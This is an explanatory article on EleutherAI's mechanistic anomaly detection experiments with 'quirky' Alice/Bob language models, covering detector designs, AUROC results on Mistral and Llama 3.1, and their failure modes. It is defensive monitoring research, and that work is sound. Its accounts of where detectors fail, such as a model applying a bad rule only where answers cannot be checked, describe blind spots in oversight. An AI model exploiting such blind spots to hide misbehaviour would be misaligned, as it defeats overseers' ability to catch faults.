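# EleutherAI's research on mechanistic anomaly detection in quirky and backdoored language models

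## The idea of mechanistic anomaly detection and the first quirky models, 2023

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is a proposed technique for supervising AI systems. It flags inputs on which a model produces its output by an unusual internal process. The detector uses the model's internal signals and a set of trusted examples, on which people are confident that the model behaved as it should. It doesn't need labelled examples of the bad behaviour. This is most useful when people can't detect the bad behaviour from the output alone, because a correct-looking answer can come from sound reasoning or from a bad rule that happens to give the same answer.

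Between 2023 and 2025, EleutherAI tested mechanistic anomaly detection on "quirky" language models, which answer correctly when a prompt names a character called Alice and follow a faulty rule when it names Bob. Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose built the first quirky models, and David Johnston worked with Belrose on the later experiments. EleutherAI had started out mainly supporting open source AI research, and alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) later became its central focus, according to its *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther*. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,642,273 over four years for Belrose's interpretability research and her hires.

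Detection looked close to solved at first, but it got worse as the tests got harder. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) reported in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* that no detector was effective across all models and tasks. EleutherAI deprioritised the work after poor results on the model Llama 3.1 8B.

### The diamond and the cameras

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out the idea in November 2022, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. His example has a diamond in a vault, several cameras, and a machine learning model that predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. People could use those predictions to choose a plan for protecting the diamond. But the cameras would show the same picture whether the diamond stayed in place, a thief replaced it with a fake, or a thief tampered with the cameras.

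Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the older formulation of the problem, aims to read directly from the model's internals whether the diamond is really there, on the assumption that a model this good at prediction has encoded the fact somewhere. Anomaly detection is less demanding because it doesn't require translating the model's internal state into a statement about the diamond. Researchers collect cases in which nobody tampered with anything, learn how the model arrives at "the diamond appears on camera" in those cases, and check whether it gets there the same way on a new input.

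Christiano calls the way something happens in the clean cases the "normal reason". In a video of a diamond, the normal reason the image stays constant might be that light keeps bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a replica between two frames, the normal reason no longer explains the constant image, which now depends on the robber having copied the look of the diamond.

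Mark Xu, who worked on the proposal with Christiano, illustrated ordinary anomaly detection in a podcast interview with Filan (2023) with a factory that measures its widgets and holds back any that lie several standard deviations from the average. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead looks for anomalies in how a model reaches its output. In ARC's notation, f(x) is a number that summarises the model's output on input x, such as whether the diamond will appear safe, and D is the trusted set. On D, f varies around its average E[f] for certain reasons. For a new input x\*, the task is to determine how much of the deviation f(x\*) − E[f] those same reasons account for. The model may process an ordinary-looking input in an unusual way, or an outlier in the usual way. As an example of the latter, Xu described a model that has learned to add and then meets numbers bigger than any in its training.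 If it adds them by the same algorithm, the detector should not flag them.

ARC itself described a weakness in the proposal, which is that good actions can also have unusual causes. Suppose the trusted cases contain no burglary attempts. If a model later thwarts a burglar with a clever defence, the diamond stays safe for a reason absent from the trusted set, and the detector may flag the defence as it would flag tampering. Xu thought this difficulty was manageable as long as new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. With a million trusted samples, a detector can flag anything that did not appear in them and still raise false alarms at a rate of only about one in a million. That bound no longer holds when the inputs come from a different distribution, as they do by design in all of EleutherAI's experiments.

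ARC hoped to make the word "reason" precise with a mathematical theory of heuristic explanation. EleutherAI took a simpler approach. Its detectors fit a statistical distribution to the model's internal signals on trusted inputs and measure how far the signals on a new input fall from it. Testing whether this distance tracks a change of mechanism requires a model with two known ways of producing an answer.

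### Alice and Bob

Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, made quirky models by finetuning existing language models, or training them further on a small specialised dataset. The December 2023 version used only addition. Each prompt states a sum and names a character, and the model has to predict whether that character would call the sum true. Alice adds correctly, while Bob believes the first digit of every sum is one higher than it is. For 3 + 29, Alice accepts 32, Bob accepts 42, and both reject 37. The dataset needs enough sums that both reject, because otherwise a model could just check for Bob's particular mistake and never learn to add.

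In the full dataset, a quarter of the statements are true only for Alice, a quarter are true only for Bob, and half are false for both. Both characters give the same answer on that last half, so they can differ only in how they reach it.

A later revision of the paper expanded the test to 12 datasets of yes/no questions. Five are arithmetic (addition, subtraction, multiplication, modular addition and squaring). The others cover capital cities, the hemispheres cities lie in, city populations, science questions from the SciQ dataset, the sentiment of product reviews, who wrote particular books, and natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Each dataset has its own faulty rule for Bob. In NLI, his answer depends only on whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. Given a premise about a woman playing the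 violin on a stage, Alice answers differently for "She is making music" and "She is in a swimming pool", but Bob gives both the same answer because neither contains a negation word. His rule is often right by luck, so it is a fair stand-in for a bad habit that a supervisor might miss.

Mallen and Belrose finetuned each of 8 base models on each of the 12 datasets, producing 96 quirky models. They used LoRA, which keeps a layer's original weight matrix W fixed and trains a small addition BA, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, then at rank 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, so LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. They wanted to change the models as little as possible, and in the maths version the loss on ordinary text rose by only 5.2% on average. They still think finetuning probably overwrote some of the models' natural circuitry, so findings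 about quirky models may not apply to a model that learned an unwanted behaviour in ordinary training.

The questions also come in easy and hard sets. In the maths version, an addition counted as easy if its shorter number had at most two digits and as hard if it had at least four. The revision ranks the questions in each dataset by difficulty and takes the lowest quarter as easy and the highest quarter as hard. It measures difficulty by the size of the smaller operand for most of the arithmetic. For questions about cities and books, it uses population and the number of reader ratings as proxies for how well known they are. For SciQ, sentiment and NLI, it uses the average loss of the Pythia models, an open family of language models. Most of these measures modestly predict the finetuned models' performance, but city population does not.

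Detectors learn only from easy Alice examples and then have to tell hard Bob examples from hard Alice examples. People can vouch for a model's work on easy questions because they can check it, but they would want the alarm on questions too hard to check. Using hard Alice examples in the test also prevents a detector from scoring well just by reacting to long numbers. The experiment therefore tests Xu's addition case, in which the numbers are bigger but the algorithm is the same, so the detector should not raise an alarm.

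This design does not cover a model whose method never tracks the truth, even on easy questions, but gives wrong answers only where nobody can check. The model would already be using that method on the trusted examples, so a detector fitted to them would classify it as normal. Mallen and Belrose acknowledge this case and leave it to future work.

### The first detector

The detector starts from activations, the vectors of numbers that a network computes at each layer. Mallen and Belrose took them from the residual stream, the running sum that the layers read from and add to. The procedure has four steps.

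1. At every layer, train a probe on easy Alice examples. A probe is a simple linear classifier; this one takes the layer's activations and outputs the log-odds that the statement is true.
2. Run all the probes on each easy Alice example and join their outputs into one vector x. A model with 32 layers gives a vector of 32 numbers.
3. Fit a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) to these vectors. This means computing their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together.
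4. For a new input, compute the same kind of vector and measure its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

The larger the distance, the more anomalous the input.

Suppose there are two layers, and their probes' outputs are uncorrelated, with mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25. The point (2, 0) then lies at distance √(2²/4) = 1 from the mean, while (0, 2) lies at distance √(2²/0.25) = 4. Both points have a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean, but the formula places the second farther away because a deviation of 2 is routine for the first probe and very rare for the second.

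The distance also depends on correlation. Suppose both variances are 1 and the two outputs have a correlation of 0.9, as might happen with neighbouring layers. Then (1, 1) lies at a distance of about 1.03 and (1, −1) at about 4.47. Each value in (1, −1) is ordinary by itself, but the combination is unusual because the two layers' outputs almost always agree.

This second effect may explain much of why the method worked. Mallen and Belrose trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. Probes in middle layers still tended to read out the correct answer, while those in later layers often followed the answer the model was about to give. Probes in middle and late layers can therefore give conflicting answers on Bob's prompts, which rarely happens on Alice's. Detection also worked best with probes that generalised unpredictably. Mallen and Belrose suggest this is because the outputs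 of such probes often disagree with one another outside the training distribution.

### What AUROC measures

They graded the detector by AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous example scores higher than a random normal one. If three Bob examples score 9, 6 and 3, and three Alice examples score 5, 2 and 1, the Bob example scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 3 against 5), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

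AUROC is convenient because it doesn't require choosing a threshold above which an input counts as anomalous. Anyone who deploys a detector does have to choose one, and when anomalies are rare, most of the flagged inputs can be false alarms. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are anomalous, and the threshold catches 90% of the anomalies with a false alarm rate of 10%, the detector flags 90 anomalous inputs and 990 normal ones, so only one flag in twelve is correct. Yet this is a good detector by the usual standard, with an AUROC of about 0.965 if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

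Mallen and Belrose note that the shift from easy to hard questions makes the threshold even harder to set. If easy Alice examples scored around 1, hard Alice examples around 10 and hard Bob examples around 20, the AUROC on the hard examples would be a perfect 1.0. But a threshold of 3, which would look sensible from the trusted data, would flag every hard question, whether the prompt names Alice or Bob.

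### Nearly perfect on arithmetic, uneven elsewhere

Anomaly detection on the addition questions of December 2023 seemed to leave little room for improvement. Averaged over the eight base models, the AUROC was 0.995 with logistic regression probes and above 0.98 with each of the six kinds of probe that Mallen and Belrose tried. The models ranged from Pythia 410M to Pythia 12B and included Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B.

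Scores that high are a little suspicious, because Alice and Bob both answer "False" on half the statements in the dataset, which leaves no wrong answer to conflict with the middle layers. If the hard test questions keep that proportion, a detector that was perfect where the characters disagree and guessed where they agree would score only about 0.75. The probe outputs must therefore have contained some other information about the character, most likely from the name in the prompt, a shortcut that EleutherAI later tried to block.

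According to EleutherAI's later summary, the average was 0.95 on the wider set of datasets, and close to 0.99 where the models had become strongly quirky. Population is missing from the breakdown by dataset because its easy subset contains only true statements, and a probe needs both true and false examples to learn to separate them. The scores below are for two kinds of probe: logistic regression, and difference in means, which reads activations along the line from the average false example to the average true one. They come from a variant of the detector that subtracts the diagonal from the covariance matrix. Mallen and Belrose found this variant slightly worse than the plain distance, so these scores are a little low.

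| Dataset | Logistic regression | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Hemisphere | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| SciQ | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Sentiment | 0.998 | 1.00 |
| NLI | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Authors | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Addition | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Subtraction | 0.995 | 0.95 |
| Multiplication | 0.996 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.94 | 0.999 |
| Squaring | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.91 |

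Logistic regression probes average 0.97 on the five arithmetic datasets and 0.84 on the other six. Of those six, hemisphere and sentiment score as well as arithmetic, but capitals, SciQ, NLI and authors score clearly lower.

For capitals and authors, the reason is probably that the models hardly changed their behaviour for Bob, which left little for a detector to find. Another of the paper's measures divides by the gap between a model's performance on Alice's prompts and on Bob's. It gives extreme values on these two datasets, as low as −7.01 for capitals, and Mallen and Belrose explain that this can happen when the gap is small.

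SciQ has a different problem. In the version that Johnston and colleagues used, over 99% of the easy statements were true and over 99% of the hard ones were false, so hard questions would probably look abnormal whichever character the prompt named. Neither explanation clearly applies to NLI, whose labels are less imbalanced. On NLI, changing only the probe moved the score from 0.71 to 0.84.

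## A harder test and more detectors on Mistral 7B, 2024

In the 2023 test, a detector could get a perfect score based only on whether the prompt named Alice, without picking up anything about how the model reached its answer. Johnston and colleagues point out that the detectors never worked on the text itself, but the name leaves a trace in the activations. A detector fitted only to Alice prompts could react when that trace is missing.

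### Sixteen Alices and sixteen Bobs

In 2024, EleutherAI replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones, because it thought real triggers for bad behaviour would probably be much subtler than a single name. It finetuned a separate Mistral 7B v0.1 model for each dataset, using all 32 names. The trusted data used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names. Every name in the test was new to the detector, so it could no longer pick out the Bob-like names just because they were unfamiliar. The detectors still had to learn from easy questions and work on hard ones. EleutherAI dropped the capitals and authors datasets, leaving ten, because the models began to overfit before they behaved differently enough for the Bob-like names.

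EleutherAI had expected the extra names to make little difference to the 2023 detector, because a good probe for the model's answer should ignore the name in the prompt, but the scores fell significantly. Johnston and colleagues tested the effect of the extra names using the Mahalanobis distance on activations. Detection was worse or no better on every dataset except modular addition, and much worse on many. They took this as support for their suspicion that the earlier detectors had relied on the names.

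The new names probably don't remove the shortcut completely. To behave differently for the two groups, the model has to represent which group a name belongs to, and a detector might respond to that representation rather than to the method of answering. Modular addition is a worrying case, because two of the activation-based detectors scored 0.999 and 1.000 on it, even though Johnston and colleagues list it among the datasets on which Mistral failed to learn quirky behaviour. The model may have been applying Bob's rule badly, but if its method hardly changed, those detectors were mostly telling the two groups of names apart.

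### What the detectors measure

A detector takes numbers, called features, from the model and uses a score to turn them into a degree of anomaly. EleutherAI tried many combinations of features and scores.

The simplest features are activations, mostly from the residual stream. The 2023 detector reduced each layer to one probe output, but the new detectors used the activations directly, which gave them 4,096 numbers per layer in Mistral 7B.

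Attribution features describe how much each part of the model, in this case each attention head, contributes to the answer. Attention heads are the units in each layer that move information between positions in the text. A researcher could measure a head's contribution directly by ablating it, for example by replacing its output with its average output, then rerunning the rest of the model to see how the answer changes. EleutherAI measured the answer as the logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) for "Yes" minus the logit for "No". Mistral 7B has 1,024 attention heads, so ablating each one would take 1,024 extra runs per question.

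Attribution patching estimates all these effects from one forward pass and one backward pass. The backward pass computes the gradient of the Yes–No difference S with respect to each head's output o, or how fast S changes as each number in o changes. If o′ is the replacement, the estimated effect is

$$\Delta S \approx (o' - o)^\top \frac{\partial S}{\partial o}$$

Suppose a head's output is (1, 2), its mean output is (0, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, −1). Replacing the output with the mean changes it by (−1, −1), so the estimated effect is (−1)(0.5) + (−1)(−1) = 0.5, a shift towards "Yes". The formula assumes that S changes at a constant rate from o to o′, so it can be wrong when the replacement is far from the original.

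With mean ablation, each layer gives one estimated effect for each of its 32 heads. EleutherAI also tried resetting a head's output to its average along each of its top ten principal components (the directions in which the output varies most), and using only the size of the gradient. Johnston and colleagues reasoned that where Alice and Bob disagree, some internal change might switch the model's answer from Bob's to Alice's, so the pattern of effects might differ between the two. They believe they were the first to use attribution patching to make features for this kind of detection.

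To compute the probe shift feature, EleutherAI trained a linear probe at a middle layer to predict the model's final answer, then estimated how much ablating an earlier attention head would change the probe's output and the final answer. The feature is the difference between these two changes. If an ablation changes the probe's output but barely changes the final answer, the later layers are probably not using the information that the probe reads.

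Two other methods didn't use the trusted data to learn what normal processing looks like. For misconception contrast, EleutherAI trained a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, both generated automatically, and used its output as the anomaly score. The idea came from Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave on a trigger. For prompt rephrasing, EleutherAI asked the question, added that one possible answer was "No", asked it again and measured how far the model's answer shifted. EleutherAI hoped the model would be either easier or harder to sway when it answered as Bob.

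### How the detectors score an input

EleutherAI tested the detectors in two settings. An online detector learns from trusted data alone and judges each new input as it arrives, which is what an operator would need to stop the first instance of bad behaviour. An offline detector also gets the whole unlabelled test batch. The batch should make detection easier when the anomalies have something in common, as they do here because Bob has one faulty rule per dataset, but it might not help if every anomaly were of a new kind.

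The main online score was the Mahalanobis distance from the trusted mean, computed for each layer and then combined across layers. It works best when the trusted data form a single cluster. If they form two clusters, the mean lies between them, and a point at the mean gets a distance of zero even though no trusted example is near it.

The local outlier factor avoids this problem by comparing how crowded the area around a point is with how crowded the areas around its neighbours are. Roughly, if the nearest trusted examples lie 6 units from a new point but only 2 units from their own neighbours, the factor is about 3. A value near 1 means the point fits in with its neighbours.

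For the offline setting, EleutherAI tried a likelihood ratio method, which fits one Gaussian to the trusted data and another to the test batch. It treats an input as suspicious if it is improbable under the first but ordinary under the second. The Gaussian mixture method starts with the same two Gaussians, calculates the probability that each test point belongs to one or the other, refits them using those probabilities, and repeats until they stop changing. Refitting made little difference, changing the score at the best layer by at most 0.016 on the seven datasets where EleutherAI reported both methods.

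The quantum entropy score did best. EleutherAI adapted it from a method for finding poisoned examples in training data. Johnston and colleagues note that the original method assumes anomalies are rare and there is no trusted set, whereas anomalies were common in their test and they had a trusted set.

The score starts by whitening the data, or rescaling them so that the trusted examples have a variance of 1 in every direction. An input x becomes z = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ), where μ and Σ are the trusted mean and covariance, and the length of z is the Mahalanobis distance. Let C be the covariance matrix of the test batch after the same rescaling. The score is

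$$q(x) = \frac{z^\top Q z}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\left(\frac{\alpha\,(C - I)}{\lVert C \rVert - 1}\right)$$

Here I is the identity matrix, ‖C‖ is the batch's largest variance in any direction, Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and α sets how much more weight directions with extra variance get in the score. When α is 0, all directions count equally and the score ranks inputs in the same order as the Mahalanobis distance. When α is very large, only the direction with the most extra variance counts.

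Suppose the whitened test batch has two directions, with a variance of 9 in the first and 1 in the second. With α = 4, the first direction gets a weight of e⁴, or about 54.6, and the second gets 1. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) both have a Mahalanobis distance of 3, but their quantum entropy scores are about 8.8 and 0.16.

This helps if Bob's examples sit apart from Alice's, because the gap between the two groups increases the test batch's variance along the line that joins them. But the score will also favour a direction in which hard questions vary more than easy ones for some unrelated reason.

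### Strong averages and three difficult datasets

In EleutherAI's first update, the Mahalanobis distance on activations had the highest average online AUROC, 0.871. Attribution features reached 0.852 with the local outlier factor and principal component ablation, and 0.849 with mean ablation. Misconception contrast averaged 0.642 but reached 0.912 on population. Prompt rephrasing averaged 0.506, no better than guessing. Offline, the quantum entropy score on activations averaged 0.936.

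Detection was nearly perfect on most datasets and poor on the rest. The attribution and probe shift columns below both use the local outlier factor, and the attribution column also uses mean ablation.

| Dataset | Activations, Mahalanobis (online) | Attribution (online) | Probe shift (online) | Activations, quantum entropy (offline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
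| Subtraction | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.885 | 0.960 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | not reported | 0.966 | 0.976 | not reported |
| Population | 1.000 | 0.909 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 0.853 | 0.941 | 1.000 |
| NLI | 0.568 | 0.925 | 0.889 | 0.814 |
| SciQ | 0.595 | 0.642 | 0.493 | 0.637 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.434 | 0.409 | 0.975 |

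EleutherAI's plots of the activations give some idea of why. On population, at layer 16, the Alice-like and Bob-like examples separate clearly along the direction of greatest variation. The second direction separates the trusted examples from the normal test examples, so the shift from easy to hard questions also shows up, but mostly along a different axis. On sentiment, at the same layer, true statements separate from false ones, but the two groups of names overlap. The names separate slightly by layer 28.

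Two datasets account for about nine tenths of the difference between the two activation averages. With the test batch, sentiment rose from 0.687 to 0.975 and NLI from 0.568 to 0.814. A direction that separates Bob from Alice must therefore exist in the sentiment activations, but the trusted data alone weren't enough to identify it as important.

Some results were worse than guessing. On the SciQ questions where Alice and Bob disagree, one probe shift detector scored 0.079, so it nearly always ranked Alice's examples as more anomalous than Bob's. SciQ's label imbalance probably explains this, because when the characters disagree on a hard question, Bob usually gives the "true" answer familiar from the trusted data.

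On average, the Mahalanobis detector on activations did about as well on examples where the characters agree (0.866) as on those where they disagree (0.856), so it was not just detecting wrong answers. However, a detector that responded only to the group of names would produce the same pattern.

Choosing a layer is another practical difficulty. On sentiment, attribution with the principal component ablation scored 0.552 when EleutherAI combined the layers and 0.817 at layer 25 alone. EleutherAI picked layer 25 because it had the best average score across datasets, but calculating that average required labels showing which examples were Bob's. Someone looking for an unknown anomaly wouldn't have those labels.

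### Whether attribution patching helped

Attribution patching was the more mechanistic approach, since it measures how the model's components affect the answer and not just what the activations look like. EleutherAI concluded in the first update that it had not found a compelling way to improve detection with attribution patching.

The averages in the first update understate the advantage of activations, because the attribution and probe shift averages include squaring, a fairly easy dataset for which EleutherAI gave no activation results. Without squaring, the best attribution detector and the probe shift detector both average about 0.839, compared with 0.871 for activations.

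The April 2025 paper seems to reverse the order. Johnston and colleagues list activations with the Mahalanobis distance at 0.816 on Mistral, behind attribution at 0.850 and probe shift at 0.852. They don't explain the drop from 0.871. In the results by dataset, the average score of a single layer rose slightly between the two publications, from about 0.74 to 0.76, so the drop may come from how the team combined the layers.

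Attribution doesn't have a clear lead even in the 2025 numbers. The average for activations with the local outlier factor stayed at 0.846, again without a result for squaring. On the nine datasets that all three kinds of feature share, attribution and probe shift average about 0.837 and 0.838 with the local outlier factor. The online methods are so close that their ranking depends on the choice of score and datasets. Offline, activations were well ahead at 0.936, compared with 0.864 for the best probe shift detector and 0.840 for the best attribution detector.

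NLI is the main exception. Activations with the Mahalanobis distance barely beat chance there, while attribution reached 0.925. Johnston and colleagues also found a number of cases in which activation detectors were at chance and attribution detectors did modestly better, and far fewer of the reverse. Across datasets and layers, the scores of the two activation detectors had a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.60 for activations with the Mahalanobis distance and attribution with the local outlier factor. EleutherAI later said that attribution can work where activations fail, but usually doesn't.

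Since the two kinds of feature fail on different datasets, EleutherAI also tried combining them. Joining them into one vector before scoring averaged 0.850, and averaging their separate scores gave 0.843. Neither beat activations alone. The joined vector performed much like activations, with 0.997 on hemisphere but 0.468 on NLI, probably because 32 estimated effects per layer have little influence next to 4,096 activations. Averaging the scores gave results closer to those of attribution, with 0.909 on NLI but 0.851 on hemisphere. Some other weighting might keep the strengths of both, but choosing it would again require labelled anomalies or another way to tell which detector to trust.

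### A switch near the end of the network

EleutherAI also used attribution patching to look for where the model switches between Alice's behaviour and Bob's. Specifically, it used edge patching, which estimates the effect of changing one unit's output only where it feeds into one later unit. The calculation multiplies the change in the first unit's output by the gradient at the second unit's input.

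For each Alice prompt, EleutherAI took the replacement values from the model's activations on an otherwise identical Bob prompt. On several datasets, the connection between the model's last two MLPs, from MLP 30 to MLP 31, seemed to play a large part in the switch. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each position in the text separately. The earlier experiments could not have found this connection because they patched only attention heads.

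A switch this late fits the 2023 finding that probes in middle layers often read out the correct answer even on Bob's prompts. It would also fit a possibility EleutherAI raised, that the model works out both characters' answers and chooses between them at the end. The evidence is thin because EleutherAI tested only a few datasets and the effects are linear estimates. Late connections may also rank highly partly because units close to the output tend to influence it directly.

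Edge patching can't serve as an anomaly detector because it needs a known Bob prompt to pair with every Alice prompt. Anyone who had such pairs would already know what triggers the bad behaviour.

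## Llama 3.1 and the decision to deprioritise the work

In the online setting alone, EleutherAI tried 19 combinations of features and scores on Mistral. With that many attempts, a method can come out ahead because it happens to suit that model. To check for this, EleutherAI had finetuned Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 8B on the same datasets and held them out.

EleutherAI ran its detectors on Llama 3.1 after it had stopped trying various methods. It reported the results in a second research update, published after Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and probably before the April 2025 paper, which covers the same experiments in more detail.

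### Llama against Mistral

Every method that EleutherAI ran on both models had a lower average AUROC on Llama. The figures below come from Johnston and colleagues.

| Features and score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, quantum entropy (offline) | 0.791 | 0.936 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.762 | 0.846 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis | 0.741 | 0.816 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | 0.737 | 0.852 |
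| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.730 | 0.850 |
| Probe shift, Mahalanobis | 0.652 | 0.846 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis | 0.639 | 0.827 |

The Mahalanobis distance on activations averaged 0.741 across the ten Llama datasets, but it did not score close to that on any of them. It was nearly perfect on the five arithmetic datasets, with an average of 0.993, and no better than guessing on the other five, with an average of 0.489. Quantum entropy, the offline score that gives more weight to directions in which the test batch varies more than the trusted data, scored 1.000 on every arithmetic dataset and averaged 0.581 on the rest.

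The same split appears in the averages over all the online detectors:

| Dataset | Llama, average | Llama, best detector | Mistral, average | Mistral, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.932 | 1.000 | 0.864 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.898 | 1.000 | 0.919 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.921 | 1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.890 | 1.000 | 0.878 | 0.999 |
| Squaring | 0.971 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 0.976 |
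| Population | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.909 | 0.987 |
| Hemisphere | 0.524 | 0.583 | 0.804 | 0.952 |
| NLI | 0.529 | 0.558 | 0.736 | 0.957 |
| SciQ | 0.415 | 0.572 | 0.524 | 0.642 |
| Sentiment | 0.528 | 0.741 | 0.488 | 0.760 |

Llama's lead on addition is misleading, because EleutherAI ran different sets of detectors on the two models. Mistral's averages include misconception contrast and prompt rephrasing, which scored 0.408 and 0.544 on addition. The paper gives scores combined across layers on both models for four of the shared online detectors, and these average 0.974 on Llama and 0.993 on Mistral. The drop on population is real, since the same four detectors average 0.511 on Llama and 0.938 on Mistral.

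The poor results on Llama 3.1 can't be explained mainly by selecting detectors that had done well on Mistral by chance. If they could, the detectors that looked best on Mistral should have fallen back towards the others, but nearly all the detectors failed on tasks other than arithmetic.

It is unclear what data the quantum entropy detector learned from in the offline result. According to the second update, it had easy Alice examples and easy Bob examples. The first update and the April 2025 paper both describe the offline data as the trusted set plus the unlabelled test batch. With easy Bob examples, the detector would still have to generalise to hard questions, whereas with the test batch it has already processed the questions it is judging. The test batch seems more likely, because the paper is the fuller account and agrees with the first update.

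### Sparse autoencoders and normalizing flows

EleutherAI also tried two new sets of features on Llama. Both came from networks trained on the base model's activations at layers 23 and 29, before any quirky finetuning.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. EleutherAI used the top-k version, which keeps the k most active features for each input and sets the others to zero. An unusual way of answering might then activate features that are never active on trusted inputs, and one of the scores, L₀, counts these features. If only features 1, 2 and 5 are ever active on the trusted data, a new input that activates features 2, 5, 9 and 11 scores 2. L₀ averaged 0.737.

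The other score was a Mahalanobis distance that ignores covariances and uses only each feature's variance. It averaged 0.729. Without covariances, it can't detect unusual combinations of feature values. In the earlier example of two layers with a correlation of 0.9, it would put (1, 1) and (1, −1) at the same distance.

A normalizing flow is a trained invertible function that maps a complicated distribution to a simple one. EleutherAI's flows turned an activation vector h into a vector u. On the data used to train the flow, the entries of u should be independent and follow a Laplace distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. EleutherAI used the flows partly because it already had them. It hoped they could capture structure that a mean and a covariance matrix don't describe.

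The simplest way to score an input is by how improbable u is under that Laplace distribution, which EleutherAI calls the prior. Up to a constant, the negative log of the density is

$$-\log p(u) = \sqrt{2}\,\sum_i |u_i|$$

so an input counts as anomalous when the entries of u are large. This averaged only 0.581 across the datasets. It scored 1.000 on squaring but 0.489 on addition. EleutherAI's explanation is that either the finetuning or the format of the quirky prompts had already moved the activations away from the prior. The score never adjusts for that, since it doesn't use the trusted examples at all.

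Fitting a mean and covariance to the transformed trusted examples and using the Mahalanobis distance raised the average to 0.737, almost the same as the 0.741 for raw activations. On every dataset except NLI, the two combined scores differ by at most 0.026. EleutherAI found the similarity somewhat surprising, because a flow should change the distribution of activations a great deal.

There is a possible mathematical reason, though EleutherAI didn't propose or test it. The Mahalanobis distance doesn't change under any invertible linear map. Suppose u = Ah + b, where A is an invertible matrix. The mean μ becomes Aμ + b and the covariance Σ becomes AΣAᵀ, so the squared distance is

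$$(h-\mu)^\top A^\top (A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1} A\,(h-\mu) = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

In one dimension, doubling every number doubles both a point's deviation from the mean and the standard deviation, so their ratio doesn't change. If the flow is roughly linear over the small region that the quirky prompts occupy, it would barely change the Mahalanobis distance, even if it is very nonlinear elsewhere. A linear flow would leave the distance exactly unchanged only if the trusted data determined the whole covariance matrix. EleutherAI mentioned in its first update that its datasets were small compared with the number of dimensions, so in practice this would be approximate at best.

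Linearity can't explain the sparse autoencoder's similar results, since keeping only the top k features is far from linear. Across datasets and layers, the AUROC of its L₀ score had a correlation of 0.99 with that of the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, compared with 0.97 for the local outlier factor and 0.60 for attribution. Johnston and colleagues suggest that most activation-based detectors draw the same distinctions.

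That may be right, but these correlations are weaker evidence for it than they look, because they compare AUROC scores for whole datasets, not scores for individual inputs. When two detectors both score near 1.0 on the same half of the datasets and near 0.5 on the other half, their AUROCs will be highly correlated even if they flag different inputs within a dataset. The correlations do show that changing the features or the score rarely made detection work on a difficult dataset.

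### Whether Llama was quirky enough

A detector can't find anomalous behaviour that the model never learned, so weak finetuning is an obvious suspect. EleutherAI measured it as quirkiness, or how far the model's answers shift towards the named character's labels when the name in the prompt changes. Let L(Alice, Bob) be the model's average loss on prompts that name Alice, measured against Bob's labels, and define the other combinations in the same way. There are two gaps:

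$$g_A = L(\text{Alice},\text{Bob}) - L(\text{Alice},\text{Alice}), \qquad g_B = L(\text{Bob},\text{Alice}) - L(\text{Bob},\text{Bob})$$

The April 2025 paper averages the two gaps, while the second update takes the smaller one. This choice can change whether a model looks quirky. For example, on a question where the characters disagree, a model might give Alice's answer a probability of 90% when the prompt names Alice, and Bob's answer a probability of 40% when it names Bob. Then g_A is about 2.20 and g_B is about −0.41. The average is about 0.90, which looks quirky because a model that ignored the name would average 0. But the minimum is negative, because the model still prefers Alice's answer when the prompt names Bob.

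By the stricter measure, Llama scored below zero on SciQ, NLI and hemisphere, and it was generally less quirky than Mistral on the non-arithmetic datasets. EleutherAI attributes most of this to Llama being less confident in its answers. Llama also favoured the truth, giving Alice's labels more weight on Bob's prompts than it gave Bob's labels on Alice's prompts. More training probably wouldn't have helped, because EleutherAI had already trained each model until its validation loss began to rise and kept the best checkpoint.

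Llama had a lower loss than Mistral on most datasets, and Mistral was more often confidently wrong on the non-arithmetic ones, so Llama had not simply learned less well.

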